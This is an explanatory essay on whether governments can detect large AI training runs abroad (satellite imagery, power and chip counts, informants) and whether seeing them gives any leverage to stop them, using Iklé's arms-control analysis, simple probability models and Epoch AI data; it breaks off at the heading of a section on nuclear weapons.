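# Visible AI training runs and the power to stop them

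## What is the difference between seeing a training run and being able to stop it?

A training run is the computation that sets the internal numbers of an artificial intelligence (AI) model from data. For the most capable models, it uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. Projects of that size are hard to hide, and researchers have proposed that governments could regulate AI by watching and controlling the hardware it needs. This is easiest to picture when the developer is subject to the laws of the government that is watching. It is much less clear what watching achieves when the developer is subject to another state's laws, or is itself a government.

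An outsider has visibility when it knows that someone is planning or has begun a training run, where, and on what scale. It has leverage when it can make the developer stop, delay or change the run. Within one country, visibility usually brings leverage, since an inspector who finds an unlicensed factory can call the police. Between countries, there may be no authority to enforce a demand. People downstream of a foreign dam can study it in satellite photographs for years without gaining any say over how much water it holds back.

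### How a training run works

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out more or less random. To train a language model, a program feeds it text and has it estimate which word comes next. A training algorithm then measures the error and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced that error. The program repeats this over trillions of words. The trained model is the final list of weights, stored in a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Engineers use the term inference for running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code.

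Compute is the computing power used for training or inference, and the total is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of word-pieces in the data. For an illustrative model with one trillion weights and 15 trillion word-pieces of data, that gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would need almost three thousand years to train the model. Twenty thousand of them, running at 40% of their top speed, would need about 130 days. Many estimates use the H100 as a yardstick, so analysts often state a mixed stock of hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it.

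Amazon's cloud business has announced a cluster of twenty thousand H100s. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much power it would need. A server with eight of the chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers alone need more than 25 megawatts, before networking, storage and cooling. The buildings for such machines can cover several football fields and cost several billion dollars, and anyone building one needs permits and a share of the local power supply. These figures are from early 2024, and the largest training runs have grown since then.

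AI systems need so much compute because of the way they learn. A network begins with almost no knowledge of the world, and each example shifts its weights only slightly. Earlier researchers tried to shorten the process by writing in human knowledge by hand. In "The Bitter Lesson", an essay Sastry and colleagues cite, the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that this brought short-term progress, but that breakthroughs more often came from simple methods with more compute. Scaling laws quantify this pattern. For a given design, a model's prediction error falls along a power law as compute, data and model size grow, so each further cut of the same proportion requires multiplying the total compute by the same factor again.

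By the count that Sastry and colleagues use, the compute behind notable models doubled roughly every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The amount of computing that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more and wiring more chips together, so the physical trace of training grew along with the models.

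A finished model is far less visible than a training run. One copy may run on a few dozen chips, even though all the copies together use more compute than training does (Amazon's cloud business has put inference at 90% of its workload). The weights can also be sent over a network, and a thief or a spy can steal them. An outsider who wants to prevent a model from existing must act before the run ends, because afterwards a copy could survive even if the data centre were destroyed.

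### The case for governing AI through compute

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, base a general argument on this physical bulk. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute, and skilled people to combine them. Data and algorithms are information, which is hard to contain. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four of their properties make them practical to regulate.

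Compute is detectable, for the reasons just given. It is excludable because someone can deny a user access to a chip, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. It is quantifiable because an official can count chips and look up their speed. It also comes from few suppliers. In figures from 2020 to 2023, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, and only the Dutch company ASML built the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC's best production relied on. Sastry and colleagues rate the ingredients of AI on these four properties and give compute a "high" on all of them. They rate a trained model "low" on detectability, which is one more reason they would rather intervene earlier.

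The paper derives three capacities for a regulator from the four properties. Visibility means learning who is developing what, for instance by making cloud companies report very large jobs. Allocation means steering compute towards some users and away from others, through subsidies, public computing centres or export controls. Enforcement means responding when somebody breaks a rule. Compute can help a regulator detect the violation and also punish it, by cutting the violator off from further chips. All three capacities depend on a "policymaker", which the paper defines as any authority that can already change laws, norms or behaviour. This may be a legislature, a company's management or a coalition of states.

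An American example from the paper shows how much depends on that assumption. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. US companies had to notify the government of any run above 10²⁶ operations and to report any single-site cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. (A cluster at the second limit would reach the first in under twelve days if it could sustain its theoretical top speed.) The order could give Washington knowledge of the runs because the companies were subject to American law. A foreign government with an identical cluster had no duty to report it. The duty on US companies lasted only until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order.

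*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, repeats the four properties and adds that frontier models can't be built without compute. Excludability would let states tie verification to enforcement, but the brief notes that it also makes compute contested, because some countries already use it against others through export controls. A state targeted by these controls has a strong reason to secure chips that nobody else can withhold.

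### Who holds the switch

Detectability and excludability appear side by side on these lists, but they are separate advantages. An outsider's ability to detect a cluster depends on its size, its power supply and the observer's skill, and the observer may still have trouble telling training from other work inside the building. Whether anyone can shut the developer out of the cluster depends on who has the chips.

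Sastry and colleagues explain that a developer must either own chips or rent them from a cloud company, and that whoever has the chips can generally keep everyone else from using them, by configuring the network that carries instructions to them or, in the crudest case, by cutting their electricity. This power moves with the chips. Before a sale, the designer, the manufacturer and the governments that license exports hold it. While a developer rents, the cloud company holds it, along with the state whose courts can give that company orders. Once the chips are in the developer's own data center, on the territory of a friendly government, the developer and that government hold it. The suppliers keep some influence over spare parts and the next order, but none over a run that the installed chips can finish.

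A training run can be visible or stoppable without being both. A customer may rent thousands of chips for a run that the cloud company could end at once but does not recognise as a training run, which is why Sastry and colleagues want providers to identify their customers and report large jobs. Conversely, if a developer bought twenty thousand chips before an export ban and installed them in its own country, every intelligence service may know where they are, but no cloud company can cut them off. The site could look exactly like a rented one in a satellite picture. The difference that matters to a would-be enforcer is who controls the chips under contract and which country's laws apply.

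Engineers might one day make it easier to stop people from using chips already in their possession. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that refuse to link up beyond a fixed number, chips that slow down or stop unless a regulator renews a digital licence, and chips that start a large job only when several parties have signed it with cryptographic keys. These limits would stay with the chips wherever they went. Sastry and colleagues call all these designs "highly speculative" and their robustness unproven. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites experts who disagree widely about whether the technology could be used for checks between states. Optimists expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists consider it impossible. Even if the optimists are right, the designs would do little about chips that had already shipped without them, or about a country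 that makes its own.

### Three kinds of developer

The hard cases all involve a developer that refuses to halt or accept inspection when asked, and whose government will not force it to. These developers differ in what consequences they might face and who could impose them.

Some AI developers are protected by a great power, a state with a strong economy and armed forces. The developer may well be a private company that its own government could close within hours, but other governments cannot close it and would risk retaliation through trade, cyberattacks or military force if they tried.

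A national project is AI development that a government runs, pays for or treats as its own strategic programme. Middle-sized states can have one too. It differs from other AI development in having no regulator independent of the developer, because the official who would have to order a halt works for the government that wants the model. States have some experience of owning large computers. Sastry and colleagues mention long-standing supercomputing programmes in the United States, China and Russia, though these served science more than AI.

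The last kind is a firm in a country that does not cooperate. Its host state, the country where the firm or its data centre is, could stop the run but chooses not to, perhaps because it wants the investment or resents the request. The firm still needs customers, lenders and replacement chips, and some of these may be within an outsider's jurisdiction. Outsiders therefore have more leverage over such a firm than over a ministry with its own budget.

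The categories overlap. A great power can adopt its leading firm as a national project, which gives the firm both sources of protection. What the developer calls itself matters little to an outsider compared with who could order a stop and whether anyone could induce that person to do so.

### Iklé's question

Arms controllers faced this problem long before AI. Around 1960, the debate over a nuclear test ban centered on technical questions, such as whether instruments could detect a secret explosion. The American strategist Fred Charles Iklé thought the debate neglected what would happen after a violation was detected. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), his study for the research institute RAND, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. His article *After Detection—What?* (1961) added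 that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a state "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

A violator can discourage a reaction by threatening the other side or by promising it a benefit that it would lose if it reacted. It can circumvent the reaction by avoiding the effects of the measures, as when an embargoed country finds another supplier. It can also absorb the reaction, which means bearing the full effects and carrying on.

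*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) points out that Iklé meant his title as a real question and worked through the possible answers, although opponents of arms control have often quoted it as a rhetorical one whose answer is "nothing." Iklé did not expect much of world opinion, because people soon forget. He thought economic and political sanctions would influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones. Sanctions would also be hard to sustain, because the injured country usually has other long-term policies that it does not want to endanger over a violation that has already happened. He doubted that sanctions would achieve anything without military measures behind them.

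Iklé divided the military measures into restorative and punitive ones. Restorative measures bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement. For example, if one side tests in secret, the other resumes testing as well. Iklé thought that these would deter very little, because a violator keeps an advantage if he escapes notice and, if caught, is only level with the other side, as he would have been with no agreement. He described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if he had kept his word, for example because the injured country concludes that he is hostile and starts a military build-up that he cannot match. These can deter, but only if the injured country is visibly ready for what Iklé called a double sacrifice, the cost of the extra armament and the danger of a sharper military competition.

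The restorative response to a rival's large AI training run would be to start one's own. That might make sense for other reasons, but as a deterrent it has the weakness that Iklé described, and perhaps a worse one, since a rival who expects a race anyway loses nothing by starting it. The AI case is also harder because Iklé's violator had signed a treaty, so the injured party could point to a broken promise, whereas a state that trains a very large model today has generally not promised to refrain. Anyone who wants to stop the training run must first persuade others that there is something to react to.

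Roberts, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Virginia, revisited the article forty years later to see whether its pessimism still held. By then the United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures, many with their own inspectorates and consultative bodies, and the UN Security Council had taken on the role of final enforcer. Roberts concluded that the problem had hardly changed, even though the context was fundamentally different. He found few examples of restored compliance apart from those that followed a change of regime, as in Russia. His two main cases were Iraq and North Korea. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. This finding weakens his evidence that pressure had failed, and it shows that outsiders can misread a country for years even while watching it closely.

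Two of Roberts's observations apply directly to AI. First, enforcement had come to depend on building coalitions, and states rarely join one over a violation that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's weapons, for example, and East Asian governments took little in Iraq's. Second, many governments distrusted American claims about other countries' weapons, sometimes with good reason, but Roberts notes that they must also have found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing the violator. Governments could argue about a data centre in the same way, because its owner can say that it serves hospitals and search engines, and much of the time that may be true.

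### The chain from sight to stop

One can write Iklé's point as a product. Let *d* be the chance that outsiders see a run in time, *r* the chance that, having seen it, someone able to act decides to do so, and *s* the chance that the action then works. The chance of a stop is

*d* × *r* × *s*.

Each term is conditional on the earlier ones, so multiplying them does not require them to be independent. Suppose that *r* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.5. These numbers and those that follow are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. If outsiders have an even chance of spotting the run, *d* is 0.5 and the chance of a stop is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.5%. If superb satellites and well-placed informants raise *d* to 0.99, the chance of a stop rises to about 5%.

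This doubles the product, which is nearly all that better detection can do, because *d* cannot exceed 1 and the product cannot exceed *r* × *s*. Willingness has more room to improve. Raising *r* from 0.1 to 0.5 while *d* stays at 0.5 brings the product to 12.5%. On these numbers, a government that already detects runs fairly well and has money for one improvement should spend it on something other than detection. If *d* is close to zero, however, it should spend the money on detection, because nobody can stop a run that goes unnoticed.

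Defenders of visibility reasonably reply that raising *d* also affects the other terms. A government that learns of a run a year before it starts has time to gather allies and can try an inexpensive measure before a dangerous one. Evidence that several states can check for themselves is also harder to dismiss. Sastry and colleagues make the related point that treaties often depend on each party being able to confirm what the others do. Suppose that early and public knowledge raises *r* to 0.3 and *s* to 0.6. With *d* at 0.99, the chance of a stop is then close to 18%, more than seven times the first figure. But most of that increase comes through *r* and *s*, and whether visibility raises them depends on politics rather than on sensors. Visibility could also lower *r*, because a government that discovers how far ahead its rival is may decide to spend its effort on catching up.

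The chance that a run is stopped also depends on how many states could stop it. If three states could, and each has an independent 10% chance of deciding to, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. But states in a coalition seldom decide independently. The same fear of retaliation may hold all three back at once, and each may wait for the others to take the risk.

A state can build up and own a capacity to detect training runs, but its willingness to act depends on who is in office and what else is happening at the time. According to a chapter on the politics of verification from SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, a technical problem once solved stays solved, whereas political progress can reverse almost overnight. Developers can still learn to hide better, so *d* is not certain to keep rising.

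So far the run has been treated as something to interrupt. A developer who foresaw the interruption might never begin, and that would be cheaper for everybody. Let *G* be what the developer gains from a completed run and *P* the penalty that it suffers whenever someone acts against it, whether or not the action succeeds in stopping the run. Leaving its own costs aside, the developer goes ahead if

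(1 − *drs*)*G* > *drP*.

The left side is the gain, weighted by the chance that the run survives, and the right side is the penalty, weighted by the chance that someone imposes it. If *P* is zero, the right side is zero and the developer always goes ahead, unless a stop is completely certain. Iklé made the same argument about restorative measures, which is that an attempt that can end only in success or a return to the starting point is worth making at almost any odds.

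Solving for *P* gives the size of penalty that deterrence would need, and the answer is sensitive to *r*.

| *d* | *r* | *s* | Chance of a stop | Penalty needed to deter, as a multiple of *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.5% | 19.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.50 | about 5% | 9.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 12.5% | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 25% | 1.5 |

When enforcers are reluctant, the penalty must be almost ten times the value of the prize, even if detection is nearly perfect. If the prize is a decisive lead in a technology that the developer considers vital, it is hard to think of a penalty that large that the outsider would be willing to inflict. Iklé's three verbs fit into the same inequality. Discouraging the reaction lowers *r*, and a great power is well placed to do that. Circumventing it lowers *s*, which is easier for a developer that already has its chips. Absorbing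 it means making *P* small relative to *G*, and a government that regards the project as a matter of national survival may accept losses that would bankrupt a firm.

The developer's own costs weaken the result somewhat. Even without an added penalty, a run that costs a fifth of what it would bring in is not worth starting once the chance of a stop passes 80%, because the developer would probably lose the money it spent. Restoration can therefore deter when it is expensive for the developer and close to certain. But a developer in a race also includes in *G* the harm it would suffer if a rival finished first, which can make the prize look larger than any commercial forecast would.

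Deterrence also depends on the developer's estimates of *d*, *r*, *s* and *P*, while interruption depends on their true values. A state with a secret, reliable way to disable a foreign cluster has a high *s* and may use that method to stop a run. But the method will not deter a developer from starting one until the developer learns that it exists, and the developer can then start looking for a defence.

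## What can outsiders see, and for how long will they be able to see it?

The chance *d* that outsiders see a run in time depends on what counts as seeing it. An observer may know that a building exists, how many chips it holds, what those chips are computing, or what the resulting model can do. Satellites are good at finding buildings but nearly useless for judging models. A government usually objects to a training run, or to what it thinks the model will be able to do, rather than to the building itself. It therefore needs to know what the chips are computing or what the model can do, and these are the hardest things to learn from outside.

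National technical means are the methods a state uses to monitor another country without its consent. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list five that could apply to AI: remote sensing from satellites and aircraft, whistleblowers, electricity data, customs records and financial intelligence. They consider none of these foolproof but hope each will cover some of the others' gaps. Inspectors could learn far more, but only with the consent of the country they visit.

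### Finding the building

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, uses public sources to find AI data centres, doing much of what an intelligence agency would do in secret. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the first hint usually comes from a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. The researchers then look at satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county in Google Earth, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings on it with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: banks of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation close by.

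The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a campus at Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, where crews began clearing three zones of land in October 2023. Only two of the three zones later received cooling equipment on the scale that AI chips need. In June 2025, satellite images showed coloured smears, a sign of movement, on the fans of one building's cooling towers, and Epoch AI concluded that the building was running. In March 2026 there was water vapour above some of the towers. By August 2026 two more buildings were running, and Epoch AI estimated that the campus held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and could supply them with 170 megawatts (MW).

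But nobody was hiding Horinger. Work there started with an official ceremony, and the local government announced that one building had passed its completion filing. Epoch AI's success shows how much an outsider can learn about a project whose owners don't mind attention.

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, concludes that outsiders can mostly detect facilities above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody hides them. A 10 MW facility fits into about 2,000 square metres but produces so much heat that it needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of that size. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 kW the whole installation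 fits into a shipping container.

The 10 MW figure comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which classifies satellite images by whether they show a data centre. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure rests on this single analysis. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have methods that open research does not reflect.

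The figure may also be too high, because testers need data centres that somebody has already identified, and those may be easier to recognise than the ones nobody has found. A perfect hit rate also doesn't rule out false alarms. If a country has 200 data centres above 10 MW among 100,000 large buildings, and the program wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings, it would produce about a thousand false alarms along with its 200 true finds. Analysts would need other evidence to tell the two apart, and a mistake could be dangerous if a rival acted on it.

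Electricity data can help with some of the sorting. A utility can see a steady 10 MW load that it supplies, and most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock, as do the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US Energy Information Administration has identified, some of them as large as 500 MW. An observer in another country would probably have to steal the utility's records.

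A developer may also try to hide a site or spread a run over several. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

### Counting the chips

Once analysts have found a building, they can estimate how many chips it could hold. Epoch AI's researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans, and a statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products converts this into cooling capacity. At a Google building in Omaha they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit for the building converts to almost exactly the same number. Cooling capacity then gives the IT power, which is the electricity available to the computing hardware. The last step is a division:

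number of chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14).

An H100's share of its server's power is about 1.3 kilowatts, and a factor of 1.14 allows for computing equipment outside the AI servers, so a site with 100 MW of IT power could run around 69,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

An outsider who misjudges the type of chip can make a larger error. Horinger's Huawei chips need about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee owned by SpaceXAI, the corresponding figure is below 0.9 kilowatts, going by Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which gives it 946 MW, and by the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projected for it in June 2026. The same 100 MW could therefore mean 48,000 H100-equivalents or 116,000. To choose between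 such figures, Epoch AI uses estimates of which company owns which chips. (The comparison also means that a country with less efficient chips must put up larger and more conspicuous buildings for the same amount of computing.)

Public records can show a site's planned size before it is built. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may state the number and power of the generators and who owns the site. Other countries publish less, and without such documents Epoch AI can say little about a site's future, especially before construction starts.

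Outsiders can also start with the chips that manufacturers have sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips sold through 2025, though Epoch AI's unit is the H100-equivalent. Analysts can trace 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them. They attribute 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

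Knowing who bought a chip is easier than knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the facilities Epoch AI had identified held only 15% of the total. That share has risen quickly as Epoch AI has added sites. It estimates that its database covered 26% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026 and 46% on 3 December, although the later estimate has a range of 30% to 79%. People who trust in visibility can argue that if a small institute with commercial satellite images can locate roughly half of the world's AI compute, a great power with its own satellites and spies ought to be able to locate more.

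Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing, and they treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of a million H100-equivalents would be nearly the size of Colossus 2. The missing chips are unlikely to all be in one place, but sales figures alone cannot rule it out.

### Learning what the chips are doing

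A data center looks the same from above whether it is training a model, answering questions from millions of users, or running hundreds of small experiments. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, because rental deals are often secret. It lists three users for Colossus 2: SpaceXAI itself, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic.

A data centre's power consumption puts an upper limit on how much computation it has done. Wasil and colleagues suggest that anyone who could measure the energy reaching the site could convert it into an approximate number of operations. If the total for a year is below a rule's compute threshold, the site has not broken the rule by itself, but a higher total does not show how much went into a single model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider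 whether finer measurements could tell training from other work. They think this is "likely difficult" when the developer is backed by a capable state and wants to mislead observers. It would be easier if the observer could look at the code for a while, but that again requires consent.

Intercepted communications have a similar limit. During training, the chips constantly exchange the corrections they are making to the weights. This traffic would be a distinctive sign, but as Koopmanschap and Barten explain, it stays on the network inside the building. The traffic that leaves the building is modest and irregular.

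Business records can sometimes fill the gap. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute unless companies that rent out compute face something like a duty to identify their customers. Such a duty would not cover chips that Chinese developers own. Company disclosures also reveal little about individual runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* combines power disclosures, financial filings and other estimates for five leading developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but gives only one total per developer for research, training and inference together.

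The remaining source of information is the people who work on the project. An engineer knows what the chips are computing and may know how well the training is going. Wasil and colleagues propose that governments protect and pay such informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. They accept that payment may not be enough if the developer can keep its staff from contacting anyone. A bank employee who uses the American scheme is also protected by law, whereas an engineer who informs a foreign government about a national project would risk prosecution as a spy.

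Sometimes the information leaks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, talks in unusual detail about his company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's AI systems. The transcript alone was not conclusive, so its readers had to check what Liang said against technical papers and supply-chain data. They had similar doubts about a claim by another Chinese company, Meituan, that it had trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Human sources can reveal details that satellites and other sensors cannot, but nobody can schedule their disclosures, which may be wrong or self-serving.

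### DeepSeek-R1 and the limits of counting inputs

If an outsider knows how many chips a developer has and that it is training a model, can they tell how good the model will be? DeepSeek provided a test case in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering. On DeepSeek's own tests, R1 was about level with OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models, on mathematics and programming. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether leading models needed so many chips.

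The visible inputs had been small. R1 builds on an earlier model, V3, whose training run is described in DeepSeek's technical report from December 2024. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia sold in China. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each word-piece and was trained on 14.8 trillion word-pieces. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. If the servers resembled H100 servers, they would have drawn about 2.6 MW, less than the largest site that Clymer's program missed.

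The step from V3 to R1 was smaller still. DeepSeek let the model attempt problems and rewarded correct answers, a method called reinforcement learning. In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, the company put this training at about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of what V3 took. Somebody with a perfect view of DeepSeek's buildings would have had no reason to expect such a short job to improve the model so much.

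R1 can fairly be called a surprise to people who counted chips, but DeepSeek had shown a preview of it in November 2024 and published the V3 report in December. People who read the company's announcements were therefore better prepared than people who watched its hardware. DeepSeek also needed more than V3's training run, since the cost figure in the report excludes earlier research and experiments. The public record does not show what intelligence agencies expected. If a national project published nothing, outsiders would lose the source that gave the best warning in this case.

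R1 also caught up with an existing model and did not open up a new level of ability. Compute remains a useful guide to who is likely to be ahead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability using their scores on 38 tests. They describe a model's capability *C* by

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the training compute, *k* shows how much capability rises with more compute, and *b* stands for the quality of the developer's methods. Their average for *k* is 0.168. Better methods alone add about 0.3 points a year, and the best models improve by about 0.55 points a year from compute and methods together.

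With these values, an outsider who misjudges a site's compute by a factor of 1.5 will misjudge capability by 0.168 × ln 1.5, or 0.07 points, which is about six weeks of progress at the frontier. An outsider who believes the developer's methods are a year behind when they are up to date will misjudge it by 0.3 points, or more than six months of progress. The averages are uncertain, but they suggest that uncertainty about compute matters less than uncertainty about methods, which satellites can't reduce because methods give off no heat.

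Even having the model would not settle how dangerous it is. Scher and Thiergart note that the science of testing what AI systems can do is still at an early stage, so two governments could examine the same weights and disagree.

### How much warning there is

An outsider would have roughly 145 days to react to a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by a developer with 100,000 H100s. Each chip is capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed, they would together deliver 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second and finish the run in 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds. The site would need around 145 MW of IT power, which is far above the size below which buildings become hard to find.

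The calculation depends on the number format the chips use. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. It rates an H100 at almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in this format, and at that speed the same run takes about 73 days.

Building a data center comes before the training run and takes much longer. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), a property-news report on Epoch AI's database, puts the time from the start of construction to operation at between just over a year and about 3.6 years. At Horinger, the first hall was running 20 months after land clearing began. If the 145-day run had started the day such a hall opened, an observer who noticed the start of land clearing would have had about two years before the model was finished.

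For most of those two years, the site's purpose would be unclear. A new data centre may be for training, inference or ordinary cloud services, and its owners may not have decided which. Plans also change. Microsoft paused the second phase of a very large site in Wisconsin in January 2025, so a warning based on the original schedule would have given the wrong date. Construction also gives only one warning per building, because the developer can begin another training run there without building anything new.

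A government might prefer to wait until the run begins, but it would need to know when that happened. Epoch AI expects its opening dates for the largest sites to be right to within three months in 80% of cases, and to within six months for other sites. A 73-day run could start and finish within that margin. An agency with fresh images every day could date the opening much more accurately, but it would see only that the fans had started to turn, not whether a training run had begun.

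Larger sites make this problem worse in one respect. If a developer could use all of Colossus 2 to train one model, at the same 40% and with 8-bit numbers, the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about a week. In practice, developers tend to use added capacity for bigger runs, which may still last for months. But a government that had set a fixed compute threshold would have only days between the start of the run and the point where it crossed the threshold. The kind of coalition that Roberts thought enforcement depends on would be very unlikely to agree on even a statement in that time.

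### Growing sites and shrinking needs

The leading projects are becoming easier to see as they grow. In November 2026 the largest site that Epoch AI tracked was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, with 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 came next, and then OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW, about as much as the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW in 2028. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled about every seven months, although Epoch AI expects a pause until the second half of 2027, when the next group of giant sites should open.

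At the same time, the compute needed for any given capability is falling because developers keep finding better methods. To measure how fast, Ho and colleagues first estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had trained models of different sizes in the same way, so only compute differed. With *k* fixed at 0.168, the researchers calculated *b* for every other model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute a developer needs to reach the same *C* therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

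The range around that number is very wide, from 1, which would mean no fall, to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, they got a central estimate of 9, with a range from 3 to 40. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*. The first two Llama generations imply yearly factors of about 5 and 4 respectively, while Llama 3.1 implies 20. The researchers trust that last figure less, though they can't say what is wrong with it. They also had to assume that methods improve equally fast for small and large runs, which they could not test.

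If the need falls by a factor of *g* each year, it drops tenfold in ln 10 ÷ ln *g* years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to a tenth | Time to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 1.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 50 times | 7 months | 1.2 years |

A model that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train today would need 10,000 after a tenfold drop in the compute required, if the run lasted equally long. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to start failing at that size. A model that takes a million would get there after a hundredfold drop. Better chips shorten these times a little further. If computing capacity at the record sites doubles every seven months and power only every ten, each megawatt supports about 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before. Together with a sixfold yearly fall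 in the compute required, this would cut the electricity needed for a given capability tenfold in little more than a year. This estimate is crude because it combines two noisy trends, but electricity use matters here because outsiders detect electricity and heat, not computing itself.

Whether sites become easier or harder to see thus depends on what the observer is looking for. The most advanced model at any time will probably come from a very large site, as long as developers use better methods to get more out of their chips rather than to use fewer. An outsider who wants to stop the first developer from reaching some capability can concentrate on a few dozen places, but one who wants nobody to reach it has to watch smaller and smaller buildings every year, and there are many more of those. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000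 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before other forms of control do. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than rely on finding secret data centres. Both proposals need manufacturers and governments to take part, and they would have to begin early, because satellites would have to find any chips that disappear before tracking starts.

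Governments that wait for proof that a capability is dangerous may get it only after the first developer has trained a model with that capability. They would then have only one to three years before somebody could repeat the training in a building that satellites may miss. This assumes that the first run used 100,000 to a million H100-equivalents and that the computing power needed falls sixfold each year, which is the central estimate.

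## What happened when states watched others build nuclear weapons?

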